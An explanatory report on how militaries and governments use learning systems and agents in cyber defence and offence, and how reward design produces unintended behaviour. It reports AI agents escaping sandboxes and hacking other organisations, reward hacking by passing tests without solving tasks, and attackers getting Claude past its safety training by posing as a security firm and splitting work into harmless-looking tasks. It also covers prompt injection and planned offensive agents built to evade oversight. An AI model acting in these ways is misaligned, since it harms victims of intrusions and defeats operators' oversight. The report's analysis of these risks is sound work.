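# Military and Government Use of Adaptive Learning Systems in Cybersecurity, and the Risk of Unintended Behaviour

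## What is an adaptive learning system, and why is cyberspace a hard place for one?

An adaptive learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data or experience and keeps changing after an organisation has approved it for use. In cybersecurity, such software distinguishes hostile activity from ordinary traffic. More ambitious systems also cut connections, restore damaged machines or probe other people's networks. Armed forces and government agencies want these systems largely because attacks can move faster than analysts can read alerts. The concern is unintended behaviour, in which a working system does something its operators did not want or foresee.

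Plenty of security software does not learn at all, and much of what does learn stops learning before anyone uses it.

### From a written rule to an agent

A firewall is a filter between networks. An administrator might give it the rule "block all incoming remote logins", and the firewall does exactly that until someone edits the rule. Even if the rule is a bad one, anyone can read it. Much intrusion detection also uses fixed rules. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a signature that looks for an e-mail attachment called "freepics.exe" (Scarfone and Mell, 2007). The signature misses the file if an attacker renames it "freepics2.exe".

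A learned detector relies on patterns found in examples, so it has no such line to read. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) uses the spam filter as an example. People label a collection of e-mails as spam or not spam, the software finds patterns that separate the two, and it then sorts e-mails that nobody has labelled. Finding these patterns is called training. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent systems, training adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. These set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

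Other detectors learn without labels. They watch a network for days or weeks to build a profile of normal activity (web browsing takes up 13% of bandwidth in working hours, say), then raise an alarm when activity departs from that profile. Scarfone and Mell point out that a large monthly file transfer may fall outside the training period, so the detector treats routine maintenance as an attack. An analyst loses some time to this mistake if the detector only sends alerts, but a detector that can also block traffic will stop the maintenance.

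An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It does not have to learn. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on testing and strengthening network defences, describes scripted agents, which run a fixed sequence of actions, and planning agents, which work out a sequence from a model of the network. It also describes agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents built on large language models.

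Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn more of it. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders this way in simulated networks, because the method needs far more experiments than anyone would allow on a live one. In their simplest set-up, the network is a chain of 2 to 50 machines, a simulated attacker tries to take over as many as it can, and the defender can either scan the network or restore a machine. One of their reward schemes deducts a point at every time step for each machine the attacker controls. A run lasts 100 steps, so a defender that left two machines compromised throughout would score −200, and a perfect one would score 0.

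Training takes between half a million and 2.5 million steps and produces a learned policy, a rule that turns whatever the agent observes into a choice of action. Nobody wrote that rule, and in a neural network it exists only as weights. Even with just 13 machines, a more realistic simulator in the same study gives the defender 145 actions to choose from. The reward is only a stand-in for what the operators want, so an agent can earn a high reward without doing what they want.

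A large language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and developers then adjust it with further training. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools. A program gives the model a goal and perhaps a security alert. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, divide such an agent into parts for perception, planning, action and learning.

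In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point rate reinforcement-learning agents as good at rapid tactical choices, such as adjusting a firewall under time pressure, but weak on unfamiliar networks. This is partly because such an agent usually takes a fixed number of inputs and chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it has to be retrained for a network of a different size. A language-model agent reads text, so an operator can introduce it to a new network by describing the network. However, the model receives instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.

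### How a system can change after approval

In practice, most systems change in steps. Security teams retrain their detectors from time to time, and developers replace language models with newer versions. It is still rare for a large model to learn continuously while people use it.

A frozen system keeps the weights it had when it was approved. Large language models are normally deployed this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing matters because it keeps the deployed system the same as the one that was tested. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store what they learn, attributes freezing to the cost and complexity of updating weights.

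Medical regulators faced the same question earlier. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from those that keep learning after distribution, and noted that the products it had cleared were typically locked. By the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 1,016 devices that use machine learning, but only 15 had a pre-agreed plan for changing the software later (Carvalho et al., 2025).

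Freezing a model after training is a bigger problem in security than in most fields. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes how a frozen classifier gradually gets worse because new malware stops resembling the examples it learned from. The most common remedy is periodic retraining, in which experts label a fresh batch of samples and the team trains the classifier again. This works, but it is slow and expensive. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore compares retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when a monitor detects that incoming samples have drifted from the old ones. Both approaches produce a new system that someone can test before release.

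That moment gets shorter as updates become smaller and more frequent. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists the methods researchers have tried for intrusion detectors, including retraining from scratch, incrementally updating an existing network, and having the system generate its own labels when human ones are scarce. Self-labelling saves a lot of work, but it can also turn the system's early mistakes into training examples.

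When a system learns from live traffic, there is no longer a set point at which to test it. The NIST guide describes an old and modest form of this learning, the dynamic profile, which the detector adjusts constantly as it observes events. Unlike a fixed profile, a dynamic one does not go out of date. But an attacker can get the detector to accept malicious activity as normal by starting with a little and increasing it slowly enough.

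As of January 2026, the most advanced language models could not yet learn live at scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. What a model learns about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so it could be overwritten too. The technical barrier to live learning may be weakening. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own weights, without a training run, and became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The experiment required giving the model access to its own weights, which an operator can refuse to do.

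An agent can avoid this difficulty by carrying memory between tasks instead of changing its weights. It writes notes during one task and reads them during a later one. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights that stored verdicts and corrections from its own work succeeded 2.6 times as often as one with a fixed reference library. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) still describes deployed agents as largely static, so the practice is spreading but not yet established.

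Whether memory counts as learning is partly a matter of definition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative keeps the two separate because an operator can delete a bad note but cannot reliably remove a bad habit from a model's weights. This makes memory easier to clean up, but the difference looks smaller when the aim is to predict what the agent will do. The European Commission describes adaptiveness as a change during use, after which the same input may produce a different result, and an agent with a month of accumulated notes seems to fit. Notes can also be applied where they don't belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule, learned on one type of programming problem, that later enters the instructions for unrelated types. Similarly, a defensive agent that once noted "alerts from this server are harmless" could still rely on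 that note when the alerts are no longer harmless.

Sometimes the software stays the same but its permissions grow. US Army Cyber Command trains agents in a sandbox (a closed test environment), has people check and retrain them, and over time lets them work in the Army's own network. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Widening an agent's permissions weakens the original approval, even though it is not strictly learning. Tests of an agent that could only read logs are poor evidence about the same agent once it can rewrite firewall rules, because a wrong guess that used to produce a bad report now causes an outage.

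### Unintended behaviour, bugs, misuse and attack

A server that has dropped off the network looks much the same whatever the cause, but different causes need different remedies. An ordinary bug is a fault in code or settings. For example, an administrator might mistype a firewall rule, which lets in forbidden traffic until someone finds the line and corrects it.

Misuse means that a person uses a working system for a bad purpose. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected attackers using its language model, Claude, to break into several networks at once with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack. It was misuse because the harmful goal came from the model's users.

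An enemy can manipulate a defender's learning system from outside. For example, an intruder might plant a sentence in a document that a language-model agent will read, and the agent then follows the sentence as an instruction. Specialists call this prompt injection.

Unintended behaviour can occur without a fault in the code or a hostile person. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, from August 2026, describes the Army's plans against the background of a string of disclosures by AI companies whose agents had escaped their sandboxes and hacked other organisations. It reports that an Army official discussing an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face stressed that it was unintended, and asked listeners to think about the effects an adversary would intend.

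These categories overlap. An attacker who slowly retrains a detector's dynamic profile is committing an attack, but the detector is working as designed. The longer a system keeps learning, the harder such cases are to classify, because the harm may come from its original training, from something it learned later, or from both together.

### The operations and the terrain

Defensive operations protect one's own networks by monitoring traffic, blocking connections, removing intruders and repairing weak software. For example, the Army's Project Griffin pilot seeks agents that can adjust firewalls and patch vulnerabilities, with a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). Offensive operations disrupt, damage or manipulate other people's systems. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents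 on Its Enemies* that the US military is seeking autonomous agents for these operations too. Espionage means copying information while trying to leave everything else undisturbed.

Offensive and espionage operations often begin the same way. The intruder gets in, installs malware and moves from machine to machine. A defender who finds the intruder halfway through may be unable to tell which kind of operation it is. If an agent sent to copy files accidentally crashes a server, the crash will look like sabotage to the victim.

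Speed is the main argument for automating cyber defence, but it also makes errors more damaging. In *Speed as a weapon*, the U.S. Army calls speed the primary weapon of its cyber command. Dotterrer and colleagues expect defenders to face attacks that advance as fast as a language model can produce text. Requiring a person to approve every step slows the defence to human pace, but without that approval, an agent may apply a mistaken judgement to several hundred machines before anyone notices.

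Military organisations also rely on many of the same cables, cloud services and commercial programs as hospitals, banks and other governments, so an action against one machine can interrupt services for people with no part in the dispute. Even an agent that only monitors these shared systems will collect civilian data. Dotterrer and colleagues find nothing in current domestic or international regulation that specifies how this data should be protected.

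Attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an operation, is slow and often uncertain because attackers route their activity through other people's computers and borrow each other's tools. An agent that strikes back at the apparent source of an intrusion may hit a bystander whose machine the attacker hijacked. If a government's own agent strays into a foreign network, the same uncertainty will make it hard for the government to prove that nobody ordered it there.

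Attackers can also adapt to the tools used to detect them, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance when hospitals buy a better scanner. Malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, according to research that *Trident* cites. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) lists changing attacker strategies among the difficulties that reinforcement-learning defenders face outside the laboratory. In the simplest simulation that Bates and colleagues used, the attacker follows a fixed script, attacking on 90% of its turns and doing nothing on the rest. A human attacker can watch how the defender responds and try something else. If the defender is also learning from the traffic it sees, the attacker can influence what it learns.

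## Which learning systems have militaries and governments put to work in cyberspace?

Governments paid for automated cyber defence before they had agents that learn. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computers attacked one another and defended themselves for several hours without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, exploit them on its rivals' machines and patch its own copy. The winner, Mayhem, earned its builders $2 million.

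DARPA made the task easier than real defence. It wrote a special operating system that accepted only seven kinds of request from a program, compared with several hundred on an ordinary Linux computer. Contestants lost points for a clumsy patch, which on a working network might have cut off a hospital. The machines were autonomous but did little learning. They relied mostly on techniques that their builders had designed by hand, such as feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashed.

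The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory later funded a research programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, that did concentrate on learning. Its researchers trained defensive agents by reinforcement learning in simulated networks much like those Bates and colleagues used. The programme has mostly published papers and simulators, and the UK does not appear to have announced that any of the agents defends a live military network.

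### In use: the US Army's agents

The best-documented military agents belong to US Army Cyber Command. In spring 2023 its commander, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, told the command to adopt automation and AI. The resulting plan aimed for semi-autonomous agents by 2033, according to the Army's *Forging the Future*.

Some of the command's tools only help people read network data. NimbusAI and GuardianGPT let soldiers ask questions about large stores of it in ordinary English. According to a U.S. Army article, soldiers can then spend their time deciding how to intercept a threat that the software has already found.

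The command set up a more ambitious effort, Task Force Lexington, in April 2026, with eight to ten people to build agents for the jobs in a cyber unit, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Within about 45 days they had agents that imitated human work routines. By August the command had 17 agentic elements searching the Pentagon's network every day, DefenseScoop reported, and some agents were acting as the attacker in security tests. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents and was sharing its tools with other military cyber organisations, according to Lawrence.

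The agents start in a sandbox before moving to the Army's own network. Eubank, the current commander, said in August that an agent that makes a mistake is taught the right way and "re-trains itself". He may have meant that the command updates a model's weights, or only that the agent stores a correction. Updating the weights would give the Army a new model to test. Eubank also said the command had deliberately avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of what they cost to run and partly because AI still lacks governance.

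It is also unclear how closely people supervise the agents. Eubank said in October that all the work was "human-in-the-loop", which usually means a person approves an action before it happens. But Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, describes AI teams that check in with a human team daily. A person may still approve each important step between check-ins, or people may review much of the work afterwards. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised.

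On 12 October 2026, Eubank told the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". He credited a tight framework that limits what each agent can do. In the same talk, he spoke of reducing the guardrails step by step.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the agents will behave once the guardrails are removed. The task force was six months old, and its agents had narrow jobs. Eubank did not say how many tasks they had completed or what counted as straying. Without the number of tasks, a clean record is hard to interpret. An agent that misbehaves once in every thousand tasks on average still has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand tasks without an incident.

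### On trial: Project Griffin and Cyber Command's pilots

Project Griffin is the Army's pilot for agents that defend a network by making changes to it. In August 2026, the Army published a request to industry for software that reads feeds from the Army's many sensors, separates real attacks from false alarms, and responds through security products such as Microsoft Defender. The software must keep a complete record of its actions. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that administrators must be able to adjust the software's "confidence thresholds", which govern how strongly it may respond. A kill switch must stop pending actions within seconds, and an undo function must reverse the agents' commands, although reconnecting a server does not undo the downtime.

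More than 100 companies applied. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor, for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). That is a small sum for a military programme, as one would expect for an experiment.

The Army has not publicly settled how much the agents will eventually do on their own. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, spoke of agents that respond alongside a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, had the more immediate worry that filling the Army's network with agents an enemy can attack would make it less secure.

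The Army has two other efforts alongside Griffin. One, Panoptic Junction, already identifies possible threats, and Pugh told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the Army was considering how to let it take action too. In the other, agents would test the security of the Army's own network and its vendors. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* reports that Army computer scientists have also presented Dyadikos, a machine-learning tool that checks program files for hidden threats before soldiers receive them. It is unclear how widely the Army uses Dyadikos.

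US Cyber Command directs cyber operations across the armed services, and 2026 is the first year it has had a dedicated AI budget. Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that the command is spending this money on trials of commercial products and on infrastructure that lets operators switch between models, including Chinese ones. Switching keeps the command from depending on one supplier. But each new model may behave differently, so the command cannot assume that test results for the old one still apply.

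Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, ruled out fully autonomous use, telling Axios that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He also said that existing military rules cover the danger to hospitals and schools, and that the command checks that a model does what it is supposed to do before relying on it.

### Sought from contractors: ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE would send agents into other people's networks. According to Markovic (2026), in *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, Army Cyber Command is developing it with its own technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. Journalists have learned about it partly from leaked documents, but the organisers also published a surprising amount on a public website.

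Stanciuc (2026) pieced together the public record in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. The organisers want a tool that moves through computer systems by itself, finds targets and neutralises them. It "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems with no connection to outside networks. In an example on slides from a June event, someone loads the software onto one laptop, and the software then looks for neighbouring devices and builds a separate version of itself for each one, whether an iPad, an Apple desktop or a Windows computer. Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies gave presentations in early October, and on 8 October the organisers picked one, which they have not named.

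Among the leaked documents, Biddle found a question-and-answer sheet for contractors that describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Operators could set triggers in advance for what to attack and where. The agents would report to the Army as little as possible, hide any transmissions they had to make, and destroy themselves when they finished.

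Project Griffin's agents must record everything they do, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's must stay nearly silent. Silence suits a covert operation because a transmission can reveal the intruder, but it also gives an operator few chances to notice that an agent has gone wrong. An agent that deletes itself may delete the evidence as well. Biddle asked the Army how it would prevent inadvertent damage and got no reply. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked Biddle what would happen if an agent reached its target through an American water utility and disabled the utility too.

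This is still a plan, although the organisers have chosen a bidder. The June slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, some six months after work was due to start, but the organisers picked the winner less than seven weeks before the prototype was due. When Markovic wrote in October, it was not known whether a working tool existed. Investors evidently expect a market for such tools. Twenty, a start-up that develops AI for cyber warfare, raised $100 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cyber Warfare Startup Twenty Raises $100M in Series B Funding Round*.

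### Reported or alleged: Mythos at the National Security Agency

Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the company at first gave it to only a limited group of organisations. One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This was awkward because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

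The evidence for defensive use is fairly good. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A US official said the model had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026). By July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, was also scanning government code with Mythos, sources told The News International (2026). In these cases the model looks for weaknesses, and people can check what it finds before they change anything.

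Offensive use is harder to establish. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model. But Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, considered it unclear whether anyone had used it in a live operation. In August the Inquirer was still describing tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. It seems safe to conclude that the NSA has tested the model for offensive use. The evidence that it has attacked anyone with Mythos is much weaker, though the claims are more specific than Edward Snowden's 2014 allegation about MonsterMind, an NSA program for automatic counter-attack.

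The NSA's access has not been secure either. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned that a single government can abruptly change who may use such models. That matters even more to countries that rely on another country's AI companies.

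### Outside the United States

Much less is public about other countries, probably because of secrecy as well as a real American lead. British intelligence has said it can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Axios, but that does not show what it does with the model. A NATO research group has published a reference design for autonomous cyber-defence agents, though publishing a design is a long way from running such an agent. Israel's cyber directorate announced a national "Cyber-Dome" in 2022 and said AI would play a part in it. Little is public about how much the system learns or what it may do without approval.

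China's armed forces have published no comparable account of their own agents. The best evidence about China comes from the American company Anthropic, which in November 2025 published an account of intrusions it had detected that September. Anthropic judged that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. The group attacked about thirty organisations around the world, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

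The attackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as a legitimate security company testing its own defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude then did the slow work of the intrusion, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. It handled 80% to 90% of the operation, according to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, but people chose the targets and made a handful of key decisions in each attack.

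Anthropic also reported that the attackers broke into only a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The public attribution to the Chinese state rests mainly on Anthropic's own statement.

The evidence for later allegations is even weaker. In a blog post, the security vendor Security Arsenal described a China-linked campaign in which eight coordinated agents attacked a Taiwanese government network and handled every stage of the intrusion. The post is a reason to look for better evidence, but it does not prove what China can do.

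### Why officials want these systems

The reason officials give most often is the speed of attacks. In April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for an exercise (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). They worked through a fictional crisis in the Indo-Pacific and discussed how agents could help fend off continuous cyber attacks (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). The Anthropic case makes this scenario easier to believe, because an agent that does most of the work lets a small group attack many organisations at once.

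Eubank has said that an agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. This estimate comes from the commander responsible for the programme and includes no comparison of quality. More importantly, it concerns analysis, which a person can review before anyone touches the network, so it supports tools like NimbusAI at least as well as it supports agents that act alone. The same is true of using Mythos to find flaws before an attacker does. Speed is a better argument for autonomous action when an intruder is already moving between machines, because the intruder may compromise another one with every minute spent waiting for approval.

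Staff shortages are the other practical argument. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command has to supplement its workforce and that building agents is the fastest and easiest way to do so. A federal programme that set out to hire 1,000 technologists had hired only 10 by May 2026, according to a Nextgov headline.

The government has itself caused some of the shortage of skilled people that led it to automate, however. In October 2026 the Pentagon was days away from launching a new incentive scheme that many cyber troops expected to cut their pay. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that it then let the services keep their old schemes for a year. Experts had warned that the cuts could badly hurt morale.

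Agents also need skilled people to train them, check their work and notice when a confident-sounding report is wrong. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November a senior Pentagon official called AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for cybersecurity staff. This suggests that the Pentagon expects its people to work alongside the software. Agents may well let the same number of people cover more of the network, but the savings will shrink if the Army keeps its promise to supervise them closely. Computing costs reduce the savings further, and Eubank has warned that without better governance "we're going to price ourselves out of business".

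Competition with rivals is another reason to adopt these systems. Eubank points out that "good people and bad people" are all learning AI, and Pugh has warned that the Army will be at a disadvantage if it does not answer adversaries' use of it. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 also commits to agents for both defence and disruption. If Anthropic is right that the attackers were linked to a state, the 2025 espionage campaign supports part of this argument, since it shows that such attackers will use agents as soon as the agents are useful.

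An agent can be reliable enough for an attacker well before it is reliable enough for a defender. Claude's invented passwords did little harm to the attackers, who could discard a bad result and try the next target. A defender's agent that is wrong equally often might lock out legitimate users or shut down a working server, and the defender would have to repair the damage. The campaign therefore does not show that defenders should give their agents as much freedom as the attackers did. It is weaker support for ECHOTRIBBLE, because a better American attack agent would not by itself have protected any of the thirty targets. The case for offensive agents has to rest on deterrence, on disrupting attackers before they strike, or on their value in war, and there is little public evidence on any of these.

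## How does training produce behaviour that nobody asked for?

An agent that shuts down a working server may be doing what its training rewarded. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a numerical score to maximise, and network defence is hard to express as one. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as minimising an attacker's disruption while ordinary users carry on as normal. The paper grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, and one co-author works at the NSA. It gives an example of a typical reward, which deducts 2 points when an attacker compromises a machine, deducts 1 point when the agent restores a machine to a clean state, and adds 0.1 when the agent leaves the network alone.

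Researchers call a reward misspecified when an agent can earn it without achieving the intended goal. Designers can easily miss this flaw until an agent exploits it.

### A score in place of a goal

Suppose a defender in a simulated network loses 1 point for every step an intruder spends on a machine, and 5 points for cleaning that machine. Cleaning works at once and the intruder does not return. With 20 steps left in the run, the defender loses 20 points by ignoring the intruder and 5 by cleaning, so a well-trained defender cleans. With 4 steps left, it loses only 4 points by ignoring the intruder, so the best-scoring defender leaves the intruder alone.

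Whoever chose these numbers presumably wanted to discourage needless cleaning, not to make the defender give up near the end. But giving up near the end maximises this reward. A real network has no last step, so a defender that gave up would leave the intruder in place.

A less visible number can have the same effect. Training usually counts later points for less than immediate ones, by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. The agent learns to maximise

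r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. Bates and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 in their main experiments, which would barely change the example. With a factor of 0.8, however, an intruder who stayed for ever would cost 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which never exceeds 5. Cleaning would then never pay, no matter how long the run lasted.

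If the reward penalises neither cleaning nor lost service, the defender may as well clean something at every step, whether or not an intruder is there. Bates and colleagues trained agents on two rewards that did not penalise restoring a machine. In one set-up, where the attacker always moved first, these agents restored a machine on all 100 steps of a 100-step run. This was the best possible strategy in that simulation, because nobody was using the machines. On a working network, each restoration could interrupt someone's work. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may defend well and still badly disrupt normal traffic.

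Penalising downtime is the obvious remedy, but someone then has to decide how many minutes without e-mail are as bad as one compromised laptop, and the agent will apply that ratio even in situations that person never considered. In the reward that comes with Yawning Titan, a simulator that Bates and colleagues used, isolating a machine loses 10 points, doing nothing earns half a point, and compromised machines carry no penalty until they make up more than 30% of the network. Under those rules alone, an agent defending 50 machines could let an attacker hold 15 of them and still earn half a point per step for doing nothing. The researchers found no clear justification for the size of the numbers.

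### Five rewards in two simulated networks

Bates and colleagues, funded by the British defence programme Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, tested how much the choice of reward matters. They used the chains of machines described earlier in Yawning Titan, in five sizes from 2 to 50 machines. In the fuller version reported here, the defender could place decoys as well as scan and restore. The researchers compared five rewards, trained 25 separate agents for each combination of reward and set-up, and tested every agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

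Different rewards produce points on different scales, so comparing agents' points cannot show which one defends better. The researchers instead counted compromised machines, once partway through each step and once at its end, and took the higher count as the ground-truth score. If an attacker holds three machines partway through a step and the defender then wins one back, the score is 3. Ordinary evaluations count only at the end of the step, so they would record 2.

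They also measured conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst cases, here the worst 5% of episodes. For an agent with 1,000 test episodes, that is the average of the worst 50. If one defender has one compromised machine in every episode, and another averages 0.5 in 950 episodes and 10.5 in the remaining 50, both average 1.0 overall, but their conditional values at risk are 1.0 and 10.5 respectively.

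The table gives the Yawning Titan results, averaged over all network sizes and orders of play. Lower numbers are better.

| Reward at each step | Compromised machines, on average | Conditional value at risk (worst 5%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 |
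| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 |

The complex reward, in the third row, is a tidied-up version of the rewards most such simulators use. Agents trained on it left about three times as many machines compromised as agents trained on the best simple reward.

The fourth row is the most surprising, because deducting a point for each compromised machine is almost the same as the ground-truth score, yet it trained poor defenders. Misspecification therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training can settle on a mediocre policy even when the reward closely matches the goal, and Bates and colleagues found that training was much less steady with both of the more detailed rewards. A simple reward didn't guarantee a good defender either. A defender that loses a point only when every machine is compromised gets no further feedback once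 it has learned to prevent that.

Whatever their reward, agents defending 50 machines did much worse when the order of moves was random, because the attacker could sometimes move twice before the defender responded. Agents trained with the best simple reward left an average of 18.04 machines compromised, more than a third of the network, compared with 31.44 for the complex reward. Yet the best of the 25 agents trained with that simple reward averaged only 0.94, although all 25 had the same amount of training. When an organisation retrains an agent, a good test result for the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if the training method has not changed.

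The second simulation was less favourable to simple rewards. It used MiniCAGE, a faster version of a popular research simulator, with 13 machines in three zones. The attacker starts among ordinary users' machines, moves on to the enterprise machines and tries to disrupt a key operational server. Agents trained with the reward that only gives +1 still had slightly fewer compromised machines than agents trained with the simulator's standard complex reward, at 1.29 against 1.41. But they allowed 0.28 successful hits on the key server per episode, compared with 0.03 for the standard reward, and their conditional value at risk was also worse, at 3.11 against 2.02. Agents trained with an added one-point penalty for hits on the server allowed even more hits, at 2.56 per episode.

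The penalties in the standard reward help to explain the difference. An agent loses 10 points for a hit on the key server, 1 point for each step an intruder spends on an enterprise machine, and 0.1 points for each step on a user's machine. Restoring any machine also loses the agent 1 point, so, as in the worked example, cleaning a user's machine improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise stay there for more than ten steps. Agents trained on the standard reward restored enterprise machines about 57 times per episode and users' machines only 16 times, while those trained on the simple reward restored them 3 and 63 times respectively.

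As a result, the agents trained with the simple reward mostly kept the attacker among the users' machines. Those trained with the standard reward let the attacker gain high-level access to enterprise machines about 22 times per episode, and to the key server about 8 times, but nearly always stopped the final attack on the server. Bates and colleagues suggest that sacrificing enterprise machines to keep the attacker stuck near the target may be the best way to protect the server above all else, but they consider this untenable on a real network. They also think that more tuning might fix the simple reward's weakness.

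Which defender is better depends on what the key server does. If it only schedules meetings, the defender with fewer compromised machines overall seems better. If it controls the fuel supply to an air base, the defender with 3 hits on the server in 100 episodes is probably better than the one with 28. The ground-truth score counts a laptop and the key server equally, so it is also a proxy for what the operators want, and choosing an agent by that score alone could repeat the original mistake.

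Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards as a default but do not claim that they are always better. Their episodes start with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent often earns the reward for keeping it clean. If an intruder already occupied the network, the agent might almost never earn that reward and would learn very little. The simulated attackers also follow scripts, and both simulators are far simpler than a live network. The study is good evidence that small changes to the reward can greatly change how a defensive agent behaves, but much weaker evidence about the US Army's agents, which appear to be built on language models.

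### Passing the check without doing the task

Language models also learn from rewards. After training a model to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that a computer can grade. The model might receive a programming problem and earn a reward if its program passes a set of tests. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training can strengthen either behaviour.

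This is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Many researchers call it cheating, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. The habit can persist after training ends, when the model's weights are frozen and it no longer receives rewards.

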